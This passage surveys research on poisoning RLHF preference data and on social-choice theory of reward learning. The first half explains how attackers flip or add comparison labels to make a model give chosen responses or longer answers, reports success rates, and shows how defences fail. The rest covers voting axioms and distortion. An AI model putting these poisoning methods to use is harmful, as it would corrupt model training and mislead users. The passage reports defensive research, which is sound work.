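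The paper cites 2017 work on poisoned regression by Vorobeychik's group and Bo Li as one of its sources for the defence that discards badly fitted comparisons. The defence clearly reuses that earlier idea, but it mostly failed here, even though the test favored the defender. The defender removed 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped, which required knowing the size of the attack, and the attackers did not try to get around any particular defence.

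### Who could reach the labels

An attacker could sign up as an annotator, bribe existing annotators or infect their devices. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 annotators supplied the roughly 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in the open safety data, so four malicious ones could poison nearly 6% of it.

That is well above 0.3%, but it overstates the attacker's power, because four annotators control only the comparisons they happen to receive, while the most effective attacks choose theirs from the whole data set. The researchers tested attackers who knew and could alter only part of the data, and success fell fairly slowly, but they did this only with the robots and Atari games, not the language model. A small group of annotators could plausibly do real damage, but there is much less evidence that they could match the 100% result.

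The paper suggests that developers address access directly by spreading the work over many annotators, or by collecting several answers to each comparison and taking the majority. Both remedies cost money, but neither requires a better algorithm for finding bad labels.

### Longer answers from a poisoned model

Wu had already worked on a narrower attack in *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023). It aimed to make a language model give longer answers, which cost more because companies charge by the token, without making the model noticeably less safe. The researchers selected comparisons that, when reversed, would reward length but have little effect on judgments of harm.

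With 5% of the labels flipped, the poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one to 73% of prompts, compared with 57% for flips chosen at random from suitable candidates. The attack raised the average length from 63 to 86 tokens and the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, while random flips raised the harmful share to 13.7%. Discarding the 5% of comparisons that the model fitted worst only modestly weakened the attack, and it increased the harmful share to 12%.

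The researchers acknowledge as limits that their largest model had 13 billion parameters and that the attacker had access to the entire data set. They also found that a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to the behavior of the language model trained on it. In one variant of the attack, the reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell from 69% to 65%, yet the final model gave fewer harmful answers (8.3% instead of 9.9%). An attack that succeeds on the reward model may therefore have a weaker or different effect after the remaining training. The 2024 paper's results of 93% to 99% show that the effect can persist through that training, but they concern one chosen response, not a general habit such as wordiness.

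Jiongxiao Wang, Junlin Wu, Chaowei Xiao and Vorobeychik worked on both papers. Xiao, at the University of Wisconsin, had also co-written the PDF malware study, as had Ning Zhang of Washington University, another author of the 2024 paper. This overlap in authors is better evidence of a connection between the malware and preference work than the similarity in methods. *RLHFPoison* belongs to Xiao's group at least as much as to Vorobeychik's, because Wang, its first author, and Xiao, its last, were both at Wisconsin.

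### From experiments to theory

Other researchers soon varied the attacker's access. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker adds new comparisons instead of reversing existing ones. Detecting the poisoned data didn't work there either, but training the reward model and the language model on separate data helped. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the attacker is the training platform. A dishonest platform can read and alter everything its customers upload, so full access to the data is a realistic assumption.

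The limit on model size is also less of a concern because *PoisonBench* tested 22 language models in eight scenarios and found that larger models weren't always more resistant to poisoning. That doesn't show how today's largest systems would behave, but it gives developers little reason to rely on size for protection.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) made the main theoretical advance on label flips in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. Their result applies to log-linear models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of its features.

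Each comparison pushes the model's weights towards the recorded choice. If the model gives that choice probability p, the push is (1 − p)v, where v depends on the features of the two answers and a fixed training setting, β. Flipping the label produces a push of pv in the opposite direction. The flip therefore changes the push by (1 − p)v + pv = v, which is the same whatever the model has learned so far.

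This makes the two-level problem much simpler, because the attacker can look for a set of flips whose vectors add up to the required total instead of predicting the outcome of training for every set. That search is still NP-hard in general, but the geometry also gives guarantees for the defender. An exact attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where g is the total push of the clean data, including DPO's usual penalty on large changes, when the model is at the attacker's target. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. These are easier to meet when the vectors are short and point in different directions, which fits the earlier finding that repeated responses made the language model data so vulnerable.

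Their experiments were small, with at most 401 real comparisons, and they built each problem so that a successful attack existed. For models that aren't log-linear, the effect of a flip generally changes during training. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier theoretical study, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), shows that an attacker who adds comparisons needs a number of additions proportional to the size of the original data set.

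Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wu and others for experiments on these attacks, very probably the published version of the preference poisoning study, and present their own theory as filling the gap left by such experiments. In October 2026, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* used one of Yang and colleagues' attacks to compare defences. Wu's influence therefore extends a short way outside the lab, although the October 2026 paper owes more to Yang than to Wu.

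Wu received a doctorate in May 2025. Wu's personal page predates the degree, so it lists Wu as a fourth-year student and gives no later position. It includes a 2022 paper on manipulating voters, written with Vorobeychik and others, and a 2024 paper that treats learning from human feedback as a problem of collective choice.

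## Reward learning as a vote: the lab's alignment theory, 2023 to 2026

Preference poisoning starts from tampered labels, but honest labels also cause problems because people disagree. One annotator may want blunt medical advice and another cautious advice, and neither is making a mistake. The Bradley–Terry formula still treats their choices as noisy measurements of a single score.

Luise Ge, Junlin Wu and Vorobeychik, in St. Louis, wrote a paper with Ariel Procaccia's group at Harvard between September 2023 and May 2024. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats reward learning as an election in which annotators are the voters, possible answers are the candidates, and fitting a reward model is a way of counting votes. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, judge counting methods by axioms, which are conditions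 that a reasonable method ought to meet.

### Linear social choice

Their model, linear social choice, describes each answer by a list of numbers x, such as a language model's internal representation of it. A voter's utility for the answer is a weighted sum of those numbers, θ·x, and the weights θ differ from voter to voter. For example, a voter with weights (0.5, 1) gives an answer with x = (2, 1) a utility of 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. The collective reward must also be a weighted sum of the answer's numbers.

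That last requirement causes most of the difficulty, because a weighted sum can produce only some rankings of the candidates, while an ordinary election can produce any of them. For instance, if three answers lie on a line, no linear reward ranks the middle one first.

Ge and colleagues focus on two axioms. Pareto optimality requires the collective ranking to put a above b whenever every voter prefers a to b. Every standard voting method meets this condition in ordinary elections. Pairwise majority consistency, which only some standard methods satisfy, requires that if some attainable ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must output it.

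Developers fit a reward model r by minimising a loss that adds a penalty ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) for every voter who prefers a to b. For Bradley–Terry, ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^z). Ge and colleagues proved that this method fails both axioms if ℓ(z) < ℓ(0) for some reward gap z and ℓ is either strictly convex or both convex (its slope never falls as z grows) and never decreasing. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry and the hinge and exponential losses. It proves that the method violates the axioms in some elections, but does not establish how often.

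### How a fit can overrule everybody

A method built to agree with voters can reverse a preference they all share. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain this with a single voter in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. In one version of their example, the voter has weights (0.5, 1) and the candidates are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). Their utilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so the voter ranks a first, c second and b last.

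If the reward vector must have length one, the vector that points the same way as the voter's, about (0.45, 0.89), ranks all three candidates correctly and has a total Bradley–Terry loss of 1.68. The best fit is about (1, 0.004), with a loss of 1.32, but it wrongly ranks c below b, giving c a reward of about −0.01 and b a reward of 0. Candidate a is far from the other two, so a larger first weight considerably widens the reward gap between a and each of them, which lowers the loss on both comparisons. Candidates b and c nearly coincide, so ranking them correctly barely lowers the loss.

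This conflict disappears without the limit on length. Multiplying the voter's own weights by 1,000 makes all three gaps large in the right direction, and the loss falls below 0.01.

The mistake matters even though the two answers in the reversed pair are almost identical, because a linear reward applies the same weights to every answer. The voter would prefer a new answer at (−1, 1) to b by half a point, but the fitted reward scores it almost a full point below b. An AI system trained on that reward would learn to avoid answers the voter likes.

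Disagreement among voters can produce a similar limit even when nobody imposes one. Suppose two-thirds of voters prefer a to b and the rest prefer b to a. Widening the reward gap in a's favor lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second. The total Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a gap of ln 2, about 0.69, where the formula predicts a two-thirds split. If voters disagree along enough different directions, these limits together bound the length of the whole reward vector.

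In the original proof, a majority and a minority rank three candidates, (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), in opposite orders, which limits the reward vector. Each candidate then gets a near-copy. The copy of c = (0, 0) is c′ = (−ε, δε), where ε is tiny and δ lies between 0 and 1, and both groups are supposed to prefer c′ to c. Adding the copies barely changes the best-fitting reward vector, which ranks c above c′. The fit also doesn't return the majority's ranking, although that ranking is attainable, so the same election breaks both axioms.

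Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that this proof contains an incorrect but correctable weight vector. It assigns the majority weights of (1, 1), which give c′ a utility of −ε + δε. This is negative, so the majority would prefer c and there would be no unanimous preference to violate. With weights of (1, t), for any t above 1/δ, the utility of c′ becomes ε(δt − 1), which is positive, and the rest of the majority's ranking stays as stated, so the theorem still holds.

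### Counting only majorities

A natural repair is to make the loss penalise disagreement with the majority on each pair, whatever the margin, instead of disagreement with each voter. The resulting rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues proved that no linear rule that uses only the majority results can guarantee Pareto optimality, although in ordinary elections rules based only on those results can.

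Their proof uses nine candidates described by four features. Eight sit one unit from the center, in both directions along each of the four axes, and the ninth, c\*, sits at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). A majority prefers c\* to each of the others, yet no linear reward can rank it first. With weights of (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, c\* scores 0.8 and four rivals score 1. Whichever rival finishes above c\*, five voters who all prefer c\* to that rival could have produced the same majority results, so a rule that uses only those results cannot detect their unanimous preference.

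The rule they propose instead, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, starts with each candidate's Copeland score, the number of rivals that the candidate beats head to head. It then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring remaining candidate that some linear reward can put there without changing the places above or reversing a unanimous preference. At least one candidate always qualifies for first place, because every voter's own ranking comes from a linear reward and respects all unanimous preferences.

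This rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks a majority's favorite first, and a winner never loses first place because a voter moved it up. It can be computed in reasonable time by solving many small linear programs. However, when two groups of voters separately produce the same ranking, combining their votes can produce a different one. A linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the attainable ranking with the fewest disagreements with voters, avoids that problem but fails Pareto optimality.

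Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and say they weren't trying to outperform existing RLHF methods. They assume that voters rank every candidate, whereas real annotators compare only a few pairs. This assumption makes the negative results stronger, since Bradley–Terry fails even with complete information. But the new rule is harder to apply without full rankings, because it depends on the majority preference for each pair and on which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both by sampling, but a sample can't establish that everybody agrees. The guarantees also cover only the candidates people voted on, and many reward vectors that rank those candidates identically would rank new answers differently.

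The assumption of linear utilities has some justification, because a reward model typically ends with a weighted sum of learned features. But the theory treats those features as fixed, while developers often adjust them during training. A more flexible reward model might avoid the failure.

### Bigger models or better data

Hollender and Kraiczy tested that possibility mathematically, keeping the voters linear and making the reward more flexible. Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can each still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail when the reward is a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, within suitable limits on its weights. Three voters and two features are enough for these failures in both cases.

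The constructions place enough candidates near one point to determine the reward, then add a near-copy there that voters unanimously rank the other way. They need more candidates for more flexible rewards, eight for a polynomial of degree two and a number that grows with the cube of the width for the networks. Flexibility therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward avoids this mistake, but the results don't show that large models trained on ordinary data make it often. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the results extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

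Changing the data worked better. For linear rewards, they proved that ordinary losses such as Bradley–Terry satisfy Pareto optimality, even for answers nobody has compared, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length, and if at least two voters differ. Length matters in the one-voter example, where scaling the three comparisons to equal length moves the best fit to about (0.68, 0.73) and narrowly puts c above b again. In general, though, neither equal length nor even coverage is enough alone. A developer can rescale comparisons easily, but covering all directions evenly may mean reweighting the data or collecting more.

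Pairwise majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable there. If 51% of voters share one set of weights and 49% share another, the axiom makes the reward follow the 51% entirely, and a shift of two points reverses the outcome, so a compromise may be better.

They also question who the voters should be. A large group of human raters will rarely agree unanimously, so Pareto optimality may seldom apply to them. It matters more in training methods that judge answers against a list of written principles, such as honesty or harmlessness, where each principle is a voter. An answer that is worse than another on every principle shouldn't get a higher reward.

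Nasipuri and colleagues leave the data unchanged and relax the requirement that the reward be linear. They add an individual correction to each candidate's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. This works even when no linear reward could satisfy them. However, a new answer has no correction, so they also developed a version that penalises mistakes made by the linear part alone, and then used only that part.

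They tested this on a dataset in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements about a political question. The table shows the percentage of majority preferences, and of unanimous preferences alone, that each linear reward reversed in samples of 500 questions.

| Features | All, Bradley–Terry | All, new method | Unanimous, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
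| 150 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| 250 | 23.9 | 20.6 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 500 | 20.5 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| 768 | 17.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

With all 768 features, total violations fell from 17.51% to 1.39%. The drop is less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted violations on the same comparisons they had used for fitting. There were at most 3,000 of these, so a model with 768 weights could fit them closely and still predict new ones poorly. The researchers also stopped the Bradley–Terry fit after at most 100 iterations. With fewer features, Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the new method did.

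The Bradley–Terry columns are probably more informative. They show that an ordinary linear fit reverses some unanimous preferences on real data, usually more when it has fewer features. This isn't quite the failure in the theorem, which assumes that some linear reward could have respected every unanimous preference. Here the features may have been too poor for any linear reward to do so.

Researchers outside St. Louis and Harvard directly reused the 2024 paper's work. Hollender and Kraiczy, at Oxford, and Nasipuri and colleagues, at two Indian institutes, adopted the linear social choice model and tried to solve the problem that the paper posed.

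### What voters lose, and what to ask them

After studying whether voting rules satisfy axioms, the lab asked how much utility voters can lose under a rule. Rankings don't show how strongly people feel, so a rule that uses only rankings may choose an answer with much less total utility than the best one. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best answer's total utility to the chosen answer's. In earlier models it grows with the number of candidates, which makes it useless for a language model that can give a practically unlimited number of answers.

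In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) derived bounds that depend only on d, the number of features. They added the assumptions that each voter's weights and each candidate's features are non-negative and sum to one, and that every voter's weights are a weighted average of the candidates' features. Their simplest rule finds the candidate with the highest value on each feature, then picks the one of these that the most voters like best.

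This rule has a distortion of at most d³. Every voter puts a weight of at least 1/d on some feature, and the finalist for that feature has a value of at least 1/d on it, so the voter gets a utility of at least 1/d² from that finalist. There are at most d finalists, so the winner has at least n/d of the n votes and a total utility of at least n/d³. No candidate can have a total utility above n, which gives the bound.

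No rule without randomness can guarantee distortion below the order of d². A rule that uses randomness and knows the candidates' features can guarantee 2√d, which is the best possible apart from the constant. With 768 features, that still allows a loss by a factor of 55, so the guarantee is weak in practice. The researchers' tests on film ratings and opinions about abortion were more encouraging, because the worst distortion consistent with the actual votes fell as they used more features.

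In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) asked how little a developer needs to learn from each voter, and found that one comparison each is enough to identify the average voter. The developer shows each voter two answers that differ in a random direction, adds up the directions that get a yes, divides by the number of voters, and rescales by a known constant. The result approaches the average of the voters' weights. Because utilities are linear, that average gives the average utility of any answer. The number of voters required grows only in proportion to the number of features.

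One comparison per voter can't measure how much voters differ. Each voter can be represented as an arrow from the centre of a circle, pointing towards the answers that voter likes. In one electorate, the arrows spread evenly in all directions. In another, half point roughly north and half roughly south, symmetrically. Both electorates split 50–50 on every question, so one answer from each person can't distinguish them, however many people respond. Yet in the polarised electorate, half the voters strongly like a northern answer and half strongly dislike it, while nearly all are indifferent to an eastern one. In the evenly spread electorate, every direction is equally divisive.

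The difference shows up when each voter answers two questions, one a choice between north-east and south-west and the other between north-west and south-east. Half of the polarised electorate picks the northern option both times, compared with a quarter of the evenly spread one.

Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons per voter identify the entire distribution of preferences, not just its spread. Measuring the spread this way again requires a number of voters roughly proportional to the number of features, d. Finer detail may require many more voters. For the fourth moment, which reflects how extreme the outlying voters are, their bound on the number of voters grows as d¹⁴ with two comparisons per voter, compared with d² with four.

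These results assume that a developer can find a pair of answers that differ in any chosen direction, which is hard to do with real text. Developers also usually discard annotators' identities, so they can't tell which judgments came from the same person. Keeping anonymous identifiers would be an easy change, and the theory gives a good reason to make it.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) studied language models' own choices, comparing 20 models with 360 people on simple gambles. Reasoning models mostly chose the higher expected payoff, while conversational models were more sensitive to the order and wording of the options. Neither group's choices closely resembled people's.

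### Whose idea it was

Much of the framework came from earlier work by Procaccia and his collaborators. In 2020, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia studied both axioms for learning from comparisons, without features or a linear reward. Bradley–Terry satisfies Pareto optimality in that setting, so its failure in the 2024 paper comes from the linear restriction. They also showed that pairwise majority consistency fails, but their result depended on some pairs having more comparisons than others, a condition the 2024 paper removed. The concept of distortion comes from a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein.

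The lab has a better claim to the use of linear rewards. Ge, Vorobeychik and Brendan Juba were writing about learning linear utilities from comparisons in 2024, and the distortion paper has only St. Louis authors. Daniel Halpern, who had moved from Harvard to Google, again worked with the lab on the few-query paper. But other researchers had already used linear rewards to study RLHF, and the 2024 axioms paper lists its authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who proposed combining linear rewards with the axioms.

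Unlike most of Vorobeychik's earlier work, these papers do not include an attacker. The distortion paper assumes that voters report their rankings truthfully and lists strategic voting as future work.
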